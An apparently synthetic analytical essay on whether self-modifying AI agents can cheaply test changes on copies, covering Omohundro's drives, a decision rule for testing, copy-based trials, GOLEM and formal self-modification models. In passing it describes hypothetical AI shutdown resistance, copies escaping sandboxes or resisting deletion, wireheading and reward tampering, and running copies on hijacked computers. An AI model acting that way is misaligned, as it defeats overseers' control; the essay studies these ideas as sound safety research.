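# The cheap-experimentation assumption in arguments for instrumental self-modification

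## The argument for self-modification and what it assumes about testing

Instrumental self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to itself to help it reach goals it already has. The system might rewrite part of its program, move to faster hardware, or build a new version to take its place. Since about 2007, researchers who study the long-term risks of AI have argued that almost any capable goal-directed system would have a reason to do such things, whatever its goals. If they are right, one can predict something important about a system's behaviour while knowing very little about the system.

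Many changes to a working program make it worse, though, and a system that rewrote itself carelessly could ruin its own prospects. One reply is that the system could test each change on a copy first and keep the changes that work. This reply depends on what can be called the cheap-experimentation assumption, which is that the system can run a modified copy to learn what a change does, reliably enough and with few enough resources, before adopting it. Without some such way to tell good changes from bad ones, the argument shows that good changes are worth having but not whether the system should make any.

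### A chess robot

An agent is a system that chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve its goals. The usual example in this literature is a chess-playing machine. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, suggested that its goal might be written as the total number of games it wins in the future, so a future with 9,000 wins would score 9,000. A rule like this, which scores possible futures by how well they satisfy the agent's goals, is called a utility function.

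The results of the robot's actions are uncertain, so it also needs beliefs, in the form of probabilities. For each action, it multiplies the score of each possible result by that result's probability and adds the products to get the action's expected utility. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility. Preferences and beliefs are separate parts of the program, and a clumsy change could damage either.

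Suppose the robot plays 1,000 games a year, wins half of them, and expects to continue for 20 years. Its horizon, the length of future time over which it counts results, is 20 years, and it expects 10,000 wins. Suppose it could also replace the routine that searches for good moves. This would be a self-modification, which is any change an agent makes to its own program, hardware or goals, including replacing itself. The version that exists afterwards is the successor, whether the robot edited itself in place or built a second machine to replace it.

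The robot's utility function counts the games it wins, and a faster search routine wins more games. If the robot has a reason to install one, the reason is instrumental, because nobody gave it the goal of having a fast search routine.

### Omohundro's argument

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; usually dated 2008, when IOS Press published it) makes the general case for self-modification from a few premises. An AI system has goals and acts to achieve them, and if it is at all sophisticated, it can predict and compare the consequences of its actions. It can also alter its own software or physical structure, and some alterations would make it more effective for the whole of its future. A good move wins a game-playing robot one game, whereas a better search routine improves every game from then on. Finding and installing such a routine therefore ranks above most other uses of the robot's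 time by its own scoring. In a talk at Stanford, Omohundro (2007) concluded that any sufficiently powerful AI would be under "a tremendous pressure to self-improve".

The argument is meant to hold however engineers build the system. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applied it to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, arguing that all of them face the same pressures once they pursue goals competently. He had fairly mundane improvements in mind: more efficient algorithms, more compact ways to store information, and better learning methods.

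Omohundro often wrote that AIs will "want" to improve themselves, and he called such tendencies "drives", but his argument doesn't require AIs to have desires or feelings. A drive in his sense is a tendency that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. An agent has a drive to improve itself because it ranks actions by their expected results, and self-improvement ranks near the top.

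The builders might try to prevent self-modification by blocking the robot's access to its own code, or by giving it something like a revulsion against changing that code. Omohundro doubted that either would work, because if a modification would win more games, a capable robot will look for a way around the barrier. It could build a helper machine to do the computations it cannot do itself, or add a layer on top of its unchanged program and put the improvements there. He had pointed out in the Stanford talk that it could also hire outsiders.

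Changes to goals are an exception. An agent rates every action by its current utility function, including the action of changing that function. A chess robot that came to prefer draughts would win fewer games of chess, so the robot now gives that future a low score. Omohundro compared this to a person deciding whether to try crack cocaine, who can judge an addict's life terrible even though the addict may be blissful. An agent would gain by altering its goals in some odd cases. It might, for instance, add a desire for revenge even when revenge would harm its other goals, and show this to an opponent as a deterrent. Otherwise, Omohundro predicts that agents will try to improve their abilities and keep their goals. A successor can therefore fail either by playing worse chess or by playing well in pursuit of a different goal.

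The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed these ideas into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, one can predict from the thesis that an agent will pursue these intermediate goals, but not which specific actions it will take to do so. Most people have a reason to become healthier, but it does not follow that they should swallow the contents of an unlabelled bottle. Similarly, a general reason to become a better chess player does not by itself give the robot a reason to install the routine in front of it.

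Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looked for weaknesses in the wider framework from four directions. The difficulty about testing is narrower, and it arises even if one accepts all of Omohundro's premises.

### What permanence does to a bad change

In the paper's first section, immediately after saying that a system can alter itself, Omohundro grants that some alterations would badly damage it and leave it unable to meet its goals. He then explains that good changes bring such large benefits because they last. A little further on, he adds that many modifications would be bad by the system's own standards. A change that stops the system from working ends its chance to promote its goals, and a change that garbles the stored description of those goals may set the successor to work against them. Omohundro made both points in his talk, saying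 that an improvement means better performance forever and that a subtle shift in goals could mean bad behaviour throughout the system's future.

So permanence enlarges both sides of the account. Suppose a good search routine would raise the robot's winning rate from 50 to 55 games in every 100. That is 50 extra wins a year and 1,000 over the 20 years. Suppose a faulty routine would leave it unable to win at all. That costs 500 wins a year, or 10,000 in total. If one doubles the horizon to 40 years, the figures become 2,000 and 20,000. The loss is still ten times the gain. A long future therefore gives the robot no reason, taken by itself, to adopt a change whose quality it does not know. (The sum supposes that the robot is stuck with a bad change; a return to a stored earlier version would limit the loss.)

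A long future does make it more worthwhile to tell good changes from bad ones. Suppose a test uses up time in which the robot would have won 50 games. If the successor will play for only one year, that loss cancels the entire gain from a good routine. Over 20 years, it is a twentieth of the gain. The best general argument for the cheap-experimentation assumption is probably that the agent gives up the time for a test once and benefits for as long as the successor runs.

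As a safeguard, Omohundro expected a system to study itself in detail and deliberate before it changed anything, then work hard to make any change it was confident in. In a talk at the Foresight Vision Weekend, he also said that an agent has to weigh the resources a change would take against the chances of its being good or bad. He limited the deliberation too, because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further. This outlines a decision rule without specifying how many resources an agent must use to become confident, or what kind of evidence it needs.

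His self-improving system can test possible changes both by reasoning about them with a model of its own program and by running code and observing what happens. For software, he put most of his hope in the first method, in the form of programs that come with a proof of correctness. To explain why he distrusted mere inspection, he described a project he had worked on in which about 30 lines of parallel code contained a race condition, an error that appears only when processes happen to act in an unlucky order. Fifteen researchers and graduate students looked at the code over some six months before anyone noticed the error. The story counts against judging a change by reading it, but it also weakens the case for relying on trials, since a fault that needs a very obscure sequence of events can go undetected through many runs.

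Still, testing is attractive because, if it is reliable and takes few resources, the agent hardly needs to understand itself. With enough resources to run the tests, it can guess at changes, try each on a copy of itself, discard the failures and install the rest.

### Four claims in one assumption

"Cheap" suggests a small bill for computing, and that is only part of what the argument needs. The assumption contains four claims, any one of which can be false while the others are true:

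1. A copy is cheap to make and run.
2. The trial is accurate.
3. A failed trial does no lasting harm.
4. The trial is short compared with the period of use.

The assumption looks safest for software, because an agent with spare machines could copy itself and run many trials at once. It looks weaker for hardware, because the robot has to build a new arm or processor to try it out. Even a software copy uses processors that could have been choosing moves. Omohundro's general principle for such conflicts, the resource balance principle, is that an agent does best when one more unit of a resource would bring the same improvement wherever it was used. If another hour of testing would add more wins than another hour of play, the robot should test more, and if it would add fewer, the robot should test less. Whether testing is cheap therefore depends on what else the agent could do with the resources.

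A trial can be inaccurate by rejecting a good modification or by passing a bad one. The probability that a bad modification passes is the false pass rate. This rate could be high if, for example, the robot keeps a register, a stored count of the games it has won, and the trial consists of running a modified copy for a week and reading the register. A copy that adds to the count without playing chess would get a superb result. Omohundro used this register to illustrate "wireheading", in which a system stimulates its own measure of success instead of succeeding. A tester who judges the copy by its register also treats the measure as success. Better trials exist, such as watching the games, but each still measures a proxy for 20 years of winning at chess.

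Whether a failed trial does harm depends first on where it takes place. A sandbox is a closed environment in which a copy can run without affecting the outside world, so a copy that merely crashes there wastes only time. But some faults are not exposed until the software is in real use. In 1996, an Ariane 5 rocket worth $500 million blew up 40 seconds into its first flight because the flight software tried to store a number in a format too small to hold it, a fault that no earlier run had exposed.

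Omohundro's argument raises a further difficulty for this claim. He predicted that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines and copy itself onto them. If he is right, a modified copy, which is also a chess robot, would presumably do the same when somebody tried to turn it off after a failed trial. A copy that plays badly does have a reason to accept deletion and leave the resources to the better player if both machines score a future by the total number of games that either of them wins. But the agent runs the trial partly because it does not know whether the copy still has those goals, so it cannot rely on them to keep the trial safe.

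A week's trial before 20 years of use delays the benefit very little. A ten-year trial would halve the gain, because the successor could use the new routine for only half of the robot's career. Short trials avoid that loss but can miss faults that appear late. The claims that trials are short and that they are accurate are therefore in tension, since the simplest way to make a trial more informative is usually to run it longer.

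### A rule for deciding whether to test

A simple calculation combines the four claims. Suppose that a proposed change is good with probability *p* and bad otherwise, and that adopting it brings a gain *G* if it is good and a loss *L* if it is bad. A test passes good changes with probability *s* and bad ones with probability *f*, the false pass rate. Running the test reduces the agent's payoff by *c*. The agent has three options.

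- Decline the change. This is worth 0.
- Adopt it untested. This is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.
- Test it, and adopt it only if it passes. This is worth *psG* − (1 − *p*)*fL* − *c*.

The agent should test only if the value of testing exceeds both zero and the value of adopting the change untested.

The verification cost *c* is everything the agent gives up to learn whether a change is good, including computation, time and risk. If a failed trial has one chance in a thousand of doing damage worth 500 wins, that risk adds half a win to *c*. Resource-intensive copies, harmful failures and long trials therefore all increase *c*, and a very long trial also reduces *G*. Accuracy enters through *s* and *f* instead, and no reduction in *c* can make up for a bad enough *f*.

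The chess robot shows how this works. Count wins in hundreds, so that the good routine has *G* = 10 and the faulty one *L* = 100. Suppose that only one candidate routine in ten is good, so *p* = 0.1, and that the test passes nine good routines out of ten, so *s* = 0.9. Adopting a routine untested is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100, which is −89, an expected loss of 8,900 wins. Nobody would do that. The value of testing depends on the false pass rate:

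| False pass rate *f* | Share of passing routines that are good | Value of adopting on a pass, before the test's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | −8.1 |
| 0.01 | 91% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 0.81 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.9 |

The row for *f* = 0.01 is surprising because the test is worth nothing to the robot, even if running it uses no resources. The test catches 99 of every 100 bad routines, and 91% of the routines that pass are good. But that means about ten good routines pass for each bad one, and one bad routine loses as many wins as ten good ones gain. If the false pass rate falls by another factor of ten, the test is worth 0.81, or 81 wins, which is the most the robot could give up to run each trial without losing overall.

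In general, a free test of this kind is worth having for an agent that would otherwise decline the modification only if *f* is smaller than *spG* / ((1 − *p*)*L*). With the robot's numbers, this threshold is exactly 0.01. It falls as good candidates get rarer and as bad ones get more damaging relative to the gain. The length of the horizon does not affect the threshold if gain and loss grow in proportion, so a longer horizon can justify a test that uses more resources, but not one whose *f* is too high.

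The robot gives up *c* for every candidate it tests, and only about one candidate in eleven passes when *f* is 0.001, so it gives up roughly 11*c* for each routine it installs. A perfect test, which passed every good routine and no bad ones, would be worth *pG* = 1, or 100 wins, so no test is worth running if *c* is more than that.

Testing can also fail to be worthwhile for the opposite reason. Suppose the robot now designs routines so well that nine in ten are improvements, and a bad one loses only as many wins as a good one gains, so that *p* = 0.9 and *G* = *L* = 10. Adopting a routine untested is worth 8. With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01, testing first is worth 8.09, before subtracting the resources it uses. The test, which was useless in the earlier case, now adds 0.09, or 9 wins, because most of what it saves by catching bad routines is lost by rejecting good ones. An agent in this position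 might reasonably skip the test and install the change.

These are toy numbers. Real modifications come in more than two kinds, and an agent might have only a rough idea of *p* or *L*. But the rule is enough to identify the facts needed to resolve a dispute about cheap experimentation, and whether trials use almost no resources is only one of them.

### The value of information

The reasoning behind the rule is older than the debate about self-modifying machines. *Information Value Theory*, published in 1966 by the decision analyst Ronald Howard, measures the value of information by the most that a decision-maker should give up to learn a fact before choosing. No test can be worth more than perfect information, which is worth 100 wins in the robot's case.

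A year later the statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem about information that is free to obtain. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and its history. A puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer prompted the theorem. Suppose someone is thinking of betting on a horse and can work out its probability of winning either from the single fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. On the view of probability that Ayer was attacking, both figures are correct relative to their evidence. Ayer asked why the bettor should then prefer the figure based on more evidence.

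Good argued that an agent can expect, by its own estimate, to choose better with more evidence. His agent must choose among several acts without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. It can choose at once, or it can first make an observation that involves no loss of utility, update its probabilities on the result, and then choose. Good showed that the expected utility of observing first is never lower than that of choosing at once, and is higher unless the same act would be best whatever the observation revealed.

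An agent that chooses at once must pick one act for all the possible results, while an agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result. The proof relies on the fact that the sum of the best values for each result cannot be smaller than the best total from any single act.

One can check this on the chess robot with *f* = 0.001. The robot can adopt the routine or decline it, and the test can pass or fail. Weighted by the probability of each result, adopting is worth 0.81 after a pass and −89.81 after a fail, while declining is worth 0 in both cases. Without the test, the robot compares −89 with 0 and declines. With the test, it adopts after a pass, gaining 0.81, and declines after a fail. The value of the information is therefore 0.81. With *f* = 0.1, adopting has a negative expected value even after a pass, so the robot declines whatever the result. The information is then worth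 0, but it does no harm because the robot knows to ignore it. The −8.1 in the table is the robot's expected value if it obeyed the test anyway.

Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986, and Leonard Savage had given an independent proof in 1954. Torsell also names the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who showed in 1931 that a bettor with more information has expected gains at least as large as one with less.

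The theorem implies that an agent should accept a free test. This does not establish the cheap-experimentation assumption, because the test may never lead the agent to adopt anything, as the robot with *f* = 0.1 illustrates. The theorem also depends on conditions that resemble the claims inside the assumption. The observation must use no resources, or so few that the agent can neglect them. Making the observation must not itself disturb the events on which success depends, which rules out a trial whose subject escapes.

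The agent also calculates the value of a test from its own estimate of how often bad changes pass, and that estimate may be wrong. A robot that believes its false pass rate is 0.001 will give up as many as 81 wins to run a trial. If the true rate is 0.01, the trial is worthless. If the true rate is 0.1, the robot loses an average of 810 wins for every routine it tests, in addition to the wins it gave up to run the trial.

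## The case that trials on copies are cheap

A robot that is unsure of its false pass rate can run more trials if each one takes few enough resources. The main reason to think trials would take few resources is that software, unlike a brain, is easy to copy. A program can test a change on a copy of itself, whereas a person who wonders whether a drug would improve their chess has to try it on their only brain and live with the result.

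### Shulman's emulations and Sotala's digital minds

The idea of testing on copies goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010). Shulman asked what would follow if engineers could run a whole brain emulation, a working software model of a particular human brain. Its owner could save its state at any moment and start as many copies from that snapshot as the hardware allowed.

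The simplest use of copies would be to save a worker who is rested and alert, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete it afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. He expected larger benefits from experiments, because their results accumulate. An experimenter could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest to free the computers. The experimenter could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most of these changes would probably leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but the experiments could still be worthwhile if the experimenter could delete the failures and give their computing power to new attempts.

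The plan therefore depends on deletion, and emulated people would presumably object to that. The superorganisms of the title are groups of related emulations whose members would each accept deletion for the sake of shared aims. An owner could look for suitable members by examining a snapshot's loyalties through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. Every copy of that snapshot would start with the same loyalties, and deleting each copy after a limited time would leave its values little chance to drift. This seems a reasonable way to get trustworthy copies of a tested original. It helps less with a copy that the experimenter has just altered, since the alteration may have changed its loyalties.

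Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, extended the proposal to any mind that runs on a computer, including an AI unlike a human brain. Citing Shulman, he wrote that such a mind could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, try out modifications on them, and delete the copies whose modifications proved harmful or neutral. This is a proposal about self-modification because the mind now runs the experiments as well as being their subject. Sotala granted that some modifications might cause unseen long-term problems, but replied that each copy could undergo intensive tests over an extended period. He suggested the same testing for changes that might damage the mind's goals.

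### From snapshot to successor

Suppose the chess robot adopts this method. It saves a snapshot of its whole program, including its utility function and everything it has learned. It starts 1,001 copies from the snapshot, leaves one unedited, and installs a different search routine in each of the others. All the copies then play the same opponents from the same opening positions with the same time on the clock, so any difference in their results comes from the routine or from luck. The robot deletes the copies that do no better than the unedited one and puts the best of the others through harder tests, because with so many candidates, some bad ones will do well by chance. If a copy keeps winning, the robot lets it take over or installs the same routine in itself.

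Running the copies in parallel saves time. A thousand week-long trials take a week on a thousand machines but about 19 years on one, which is nearly the robot's whole horizon. Extra machines don't shorten any single trial, though, so a robot that wants to watch one copy play for a year has to wait a year unless it can speed up the games.

A program that modifies itself may need to make a copy even without a trial. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, pointed out that a program can crash if it overwrites the lines it is executing. He expected an AI to edit a copy of its code instead, then either restart or launch the new version on another computer. If so, self-modification already requires the copy, and a trial adds only the steps of running and examining it before it takes over. Turchin also warned that two versions of similar power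 could come into conflict over which of them should switch off.

### Goertzel's GOLEM

In *GOLEM*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2014) presented a detailed design for a system that assesses possible successors before it replaces its own program. He argued informally that such a system might keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. GOLEM stands for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture, and it is a "meta-architecture" because engineers could wrap it around many different AI programs.

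Goertzel listed its parts in a later survey of his work, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). An operating program controls what the system does, and a searcher looks for programs that might do better. For each candidate *P*, a predictor estimates the probability that *P* would lead to each possible future world *W*, and a goal evaluator calculates how well *W* fulfils the goal. Together these give the candidate's expected utility:

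EU(*P*) = Σ Pr(*W* | *P*) × *U*(*W*)

A metaprogram then installs the best candidate the searcher has found. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes a more recent framework for building general AI, summarises GOLEM as a design that tests systematically before updating the base program and can roll back a change that doesn't work.

These tests differ somewhat from the ones Shulman and Sotala had in mind. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, the system ranks candidates by using a predictor to forecast their results, and it does not have to run a copy in a sandbox. A component called the tester uses the system's stored records to measure how well a predictor would have done in the past. For example, the chess robot could give a predictor its records up to last January and see how closely the predictor forecast this year's wins. That takes some computing, but the robot doesn't have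 to play new games or run a copy that might misbehave.

All the records come from programs that the system has already run, so a predictor could fit every one of them and still misjudge a program that plays unlike any of its predecessors. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) wrote that he wants systems to be capable of upgrades that their earlier versions would not have foreseen. An earlier version's forecasts are least reliable for those upgrades. He also acknowledged in the 2021 survey that it may be hard to show formally that a GOLEM built on a particular AI program would improve at a useful rate.

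GOLEM has one safeguard that a simple contest between copies lacks. In its "fixed" version, the tester, goal evaluator and metaprogram never change, so the system cannot make a bad candidate look good by weakening the test. But it also cannot improve those parts, and Goertzel saw advantages in an "adaptive" version in which everything can change.

### Copying, running and supplying a world

To test a modified copy, an agent has to make the copy, run it, and give it an environment realistic enough for the results to be informative. Only the copying is close to free. Sotala observed that one can copy a digital mind very quickly and at no cost beyond access to the hardware to run it, whereas a human child needs two or three decades before it can do productive work. But that hardware is a large expense.

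Sotala cited an estimate that the hardware to run one brain emulation in real time would cost a million dollars at some point between 2019 and 2044. At that price, the hardware to run a thousand copies at once would cost a billion dollars, and a million copies would require a trillion dollars' worth. An AI that doesn't imitate a brain might need much less hardware. Sotala also calculated how many copies such an AI could run if each copy needed 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second and the AI hijacked as many personal computers as the most successful malware authors of the time had. Assuming that each computer had become a hundred times more powerful, he got 12,000 copies, enough to run thousands of trials at once.

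In the economy Shulman described, owners would keep adding copies until renting a computer cost as much as a copy could earn on it. An hour-long trial would then cost as much as an hour of paid work. He wrote that experimenters would have to capture some revenue to fund "costly experimentation". He evidently thought the experiments would be worth the money, which doesn't mean they would be cheap.

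How hard it is to give a copy a world to act in depends mostly on what the agent does. A chess program needs a board and an opponent, and another copy can be the opponent. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, as Turchin noted, and such games can run as fast as the processors allow. The test is still imperfect, because a routine that beats copies of the program may do worse against styles those copies never play. Testing is much harder for an agent that runs a factory or negotiates contracts, because its results depend on machines, customers and rivals. It has to simulate them or try the copy out on the real ones.

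Turchin remarked that running a new version inside a simulation would be "computationally difficult". He gave no figures, but it would clearly be difficult if the simulation had to include people who respond sensibly to whatever the copy does. He also proposed a simulation with several levels, so that a copy that suspected it was being simulated would be unsure what was real and less likely to try to break out. The extra levels would require more computation.

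If the agent lets the copy act in the real world, it doesn't have to simulate one, but the trial can go no faster than the world does, and the copy's mistakes do real damage. Some current self-improving programs avoid both problems by choosing new versions according to their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that take less computation than simulating a world. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) cautions that better benchmark scores do not by themselves show improvement on other kinds of tasks.

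### Paying once for a lasting gain

Defenders of the cheap-experimentation assumption can accept these drawbacks and argue again that the modification will be in use for a long time, so its benefits may outweigh the resources that even a demanding trial uses.

Copying strengthens this argument, since an agent can install one tested change on many machines. Shulman expected some improvements to work only on the emulation that the experimenters had studied, and others to carry over to unrelated emulations. Suppose that 1,000 identical chess robots share their test results. In the earlier example, a perfect test of one candidate was worth at most 100 wins to a single robot. It is worth up to 100,000 wins to the group, which could therefore justify an elaborate simulation that no single robot could. A bad routine would also do a thousand times as much damage, so the false pass rate still has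 to be below 0.01, but the group can devote far more resources to getting it there.

The argument is weaker for an agent that modifies itself often. If the robot changes its search routine every year, each routine might be used for only one year, and the 50-win test described earlier would gain it nothing. The benefit of a test lasts longer if later routines build on earlier ones. If the first routine raises the winning rate from 50 to 55 games in 100, and the next improves on it to reach 60, the robot keeps the first gain. If the next routine is a fresh design that would have reached 60 anyway, the first test produced only one year of extra wins.

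### Changes that are easy to check

Omohundro's argument can also work with a much weaker assumption. An agent has an instrumental reason to modify itself if it can find even a few useful changes that are easy to check. In what Sotala called the simplest case, an AI that uses a standard algorithm finds a paper describing a better implementation and switches to it.

If the new routine is meant to return the same answers as the old one, only faster, the agent can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. It can use inputs recorded during normal work instead of a simulated world, and the old routine's answers instead of a separate measure of success. It also doesn't need to run a second copy of itself, whose goals would be uncertain. The comparisons can still miss an input on which the routines differ, but they avoid most of the work and risk of other trials.

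Checking an answer sometimes takes much less work than producing it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives several examples of AI contributing to AI development, including the use of AI to design a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers on which neural networks rely. Suppose the new algorithm outputs *C* as the product of matrices *A* and *B*. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check such a result without redoing the multiplication. One picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones, multiplies it by *B* and then by *A*, and compares the result with *C* times *r*. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so the chance that 20 independent checks all miss the error is less than one in a million. For large matrices, each check takes a tiny fraction of the work of an ordinary multiplication.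 An agent could also keep checking answers after adopting the algorithm.

Efficiency gains of this kind can be very large. According to a report by US presidential advisers, cited by Sotala, performance on a benchmark production-planning problem improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. Here too the answers are fairly easy to check, since one can confirm that a plan meets the constraints and costs no more than the old program's plan.

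Speed helps less in chess. According to Turchin, the depth a program can search grows roughly as the base-3 logarithm of the number of positions it examines. Tripling the robot's speed therefore lets it look one move further ahead, and even a 43,000-fold improvement adds fewer than ten moves. The new routine evaluates each position exactly as the old one did, but the robot will choose different moves once it uses the saved time to search deeper. It has good reason to expect better moves, because it already knows how deeper search improves its play. However, comparing the two routines no longer tests everything the successor will do.

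This weaker premise supports the prediction that almost any capable agent would have a reason to make itself more efficient. It covers two of the improvements Omohundro mentioned, faster algorithms and more compact storage. It doesn't cover his third, better learning methods, because a new learning method is meant to reach conclusions that the old one would have missed, so the agent has no old answers to compare with the new ones. The same is true of a new mental faculty or a redesigned architecture.

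How much this leaves out is uncertain. Turchin distinguished gradual changes, such as upgrading modules and adding hardware, from "revolutions" in an AI's architecture, goals or master algorithm. He considered gradual changes predictable and safe for the AI, but wrote that revolutions produce most of the gains in capability. His rough guesses don't clearly support this. He guessed that optimising and debugging code would yield a factor of 2, rewriting the core of the program 100, and acquiring more hardware, a gradual change, a thousand to millions. More processors running the same program should return the same results, so adding hardware fits the weaker premise fairly well. If he is even roughly right, an agent could become far more capable through changes that are easy to check. But it would not be redesigning its own intelligence repeatedly, which is the process behind the most dramatic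 predictions about self-improvement.

### Cheap experiments on the source of reward

An argument about agents that maximise reward also assumes, among other things, that an agent gives up little by experimenting. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) made this argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, which considers an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. Suppose the chess robot starts without a utility function, and its owner presses a button to reward it after each win. The robot might conclude that its goal is to win games, or that its goal is to have somebody press the button, since everything it has seen so far fits both hypotheses.

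The agent could test the two hypotheses by pressing the button itself without having won. If the reward arrives, that is evidence against the hypothesis that rewards depend on winning. Cohen and colleagues found that no observation could refute the other hypothesis, that the sending of the reward is what counts, and they concluded that the agent would have an incentive to take control of its own reward. The cheap-experimentation assumption is needed because an agent that stood to lose a lot by pressing the button might never find out whether rewards depend on winning.

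The reasoning about information also applies to self-modification. In both cases, an agent with a long future gives up a little now to learn something that could improve all its later choices. The reward argument also requires only one cheap, suitable experiment, much as the weaker premise requires only that some modifications be cheap to check.

However, the assumption that trials take little time and carry little risk is easier to accept in the reward case. When the robot presses the button, one hypothesis predicts a reward and the other predicts none, so a single press is informative. A better search routine might win 55 games in 100 instead of 50, and it takes many games to detect that difference. A disappointing press takes a few seconds and leaves the robot's program unchanged apart from what it has learned. To test a modified copy of itself, the robot has to run a second agent whose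 goals it doesn't yet know.

A robot that had concluded that reward was its goal would also judge successors differently. It would prefer the copy that was best at getting the button pressed, even if that copy never played chess.

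## The case for deciding by calculation or proof instead of trial

An agent that could work out a modification's effects in advance would not need to run a copy to test it. The chess robot could reject a faulty search routine without playing a game with it, and would never have to contain a copy whose goals it did not know. Some researchers have modelled agents that make this calculation perfectly and without using any resources. Others have asked what an agent could achieve with proofs it has to find itself.

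### Agents that know what every change would do

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, set out to formalise Omohundro's claim that agents will preserve their goals. In their model, an agent follows a policy, a rule that picks an action for every possible history of actions and observations. Each action has one part that affects the world, such as a chess move, and another that names the policy the agent will use at the next step. Naming a different policy from the current one is a self-modification, whether the agent edits its source code or, in one example, a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. In a second version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function, and its policy changes as a result.

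The value of an action is the expected utility of the next step plus the discounted value of everything after it:

value of an action = E[*u* + γ*V*]

Here *u* is a score between 0 and 1 for the next step, *V* is the value of the remaining future, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Once an agent can modify itself, the formula becomes ambiguous. The score *u* could come from the utility function that the agent has now or from the one it will have after the action. And *V* could assume that either the present policy or the new one will choose the later actions. Everitt and colleagues compared three ways to settle this:

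| Value function | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that chooses later actions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either (the result is the same) | The agent does best by making its goal trivial |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | The agent is indifferent between modifications |
| Realistic | The current one | The new one | Every policy the agent adopts still serves its original goal |

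A hedonistic agent scores each future by the utility function it will have at the time, so its best policy is to install a utility function that gives every history a score of 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the discounted total can't exceed 100, and this policy reaches 100 whatever else happens. Everitt and colleagues imagined a chess agent that submits its moves as text and finds a bug that lets it reset its utility function with a command. Once it has used the command to install the constant function, good and bad chess moves score the same.

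An ignorant agent evaluates outcomes with its current utility function, but it predicts the future as if its current policy will choose all its later actions. It therefore assigns the same value to two actions that differ only in the policy they install, even if one of those policies would lose every game, so it has no reason either to damage itself or to avoid doing so.

A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts that the new policy will choose its future actions. The chess agent would foresee that a successor satisfied with any result would play badly, so it would not send the command. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. This holds only for histories the agent actually reaches, so a later policy might act badly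 in situations that should never arise.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a related result. His agent also chooses an action and a next policy together, and it changes its policy only for a strict gain in expected value. Such an agent never changes its policy, provided that the discount factor is constant and the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program. No other policy can have a strictly higher value, because it would have to make a better choice than the present policy after at least one possible observation, and the present policy by definition makes the best available choice after every observation.

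The later theorem improves on this because it doesn't need the rule about ties. A realistic agent can break ties in any way and still make only harmless changes. Everitt and colleagues also pointed out that Hibbard's statement is true of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent rates all modifications equally, so a rule against changing in a tie protects it from changes whose effects it cannot foresee.

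### More than a free trial

These results assume much more than cheap experimentation. Even a free trial gives an agent only evidence about a modification, but the agents in these models already know what each new policy would do after every possible history. In the earlier rule for deciding whether to test, this means *c* and *f* are both 0 and *s* is 1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged this and said an important next step was a model in which the agent has to learn what its modifications do.

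Their theorem about realistic agents also requires the first policy to be optimal, so no new search routine could win the robot more games. The robot also wouldn't gain from the faster algorithms and more compact storage that Omohundro had in mind, since the model ignores how long a policy takes to compute. The theorem therefore supports his claim that agents will keep their goals, but gives little support to his claim that they will improve their abilities. It also gives no guarantee for an agent whose choices are slightly suboptimal.

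Changes to an agent's beliefs raise a further difficulty. Hibbard observed that an agent cannot evaluate a more accurate prediction model by looking forward, because it would have to make the forecast with its existing model. It has to compare the two models against its past observations instead. Everitt and colleagues described a case where relying on the existing model could do harm. Designers often make an agent try some actions at random, so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. By the agent's current beliefs, random actions usually lower its expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. Even if it calculated correctly from its beliefs, it would have removed the experiments that could have corrected them.

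### The Gödel machine

A real agent has to use time and computation to work out what a change would do. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-rewriting program that takes this into account. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself. The machine works as follows:

1. It divides its time between an ordinary problem-solving program, such as a chess program, and a proof searcher.
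2. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial software, the cost of each operation, the utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment.
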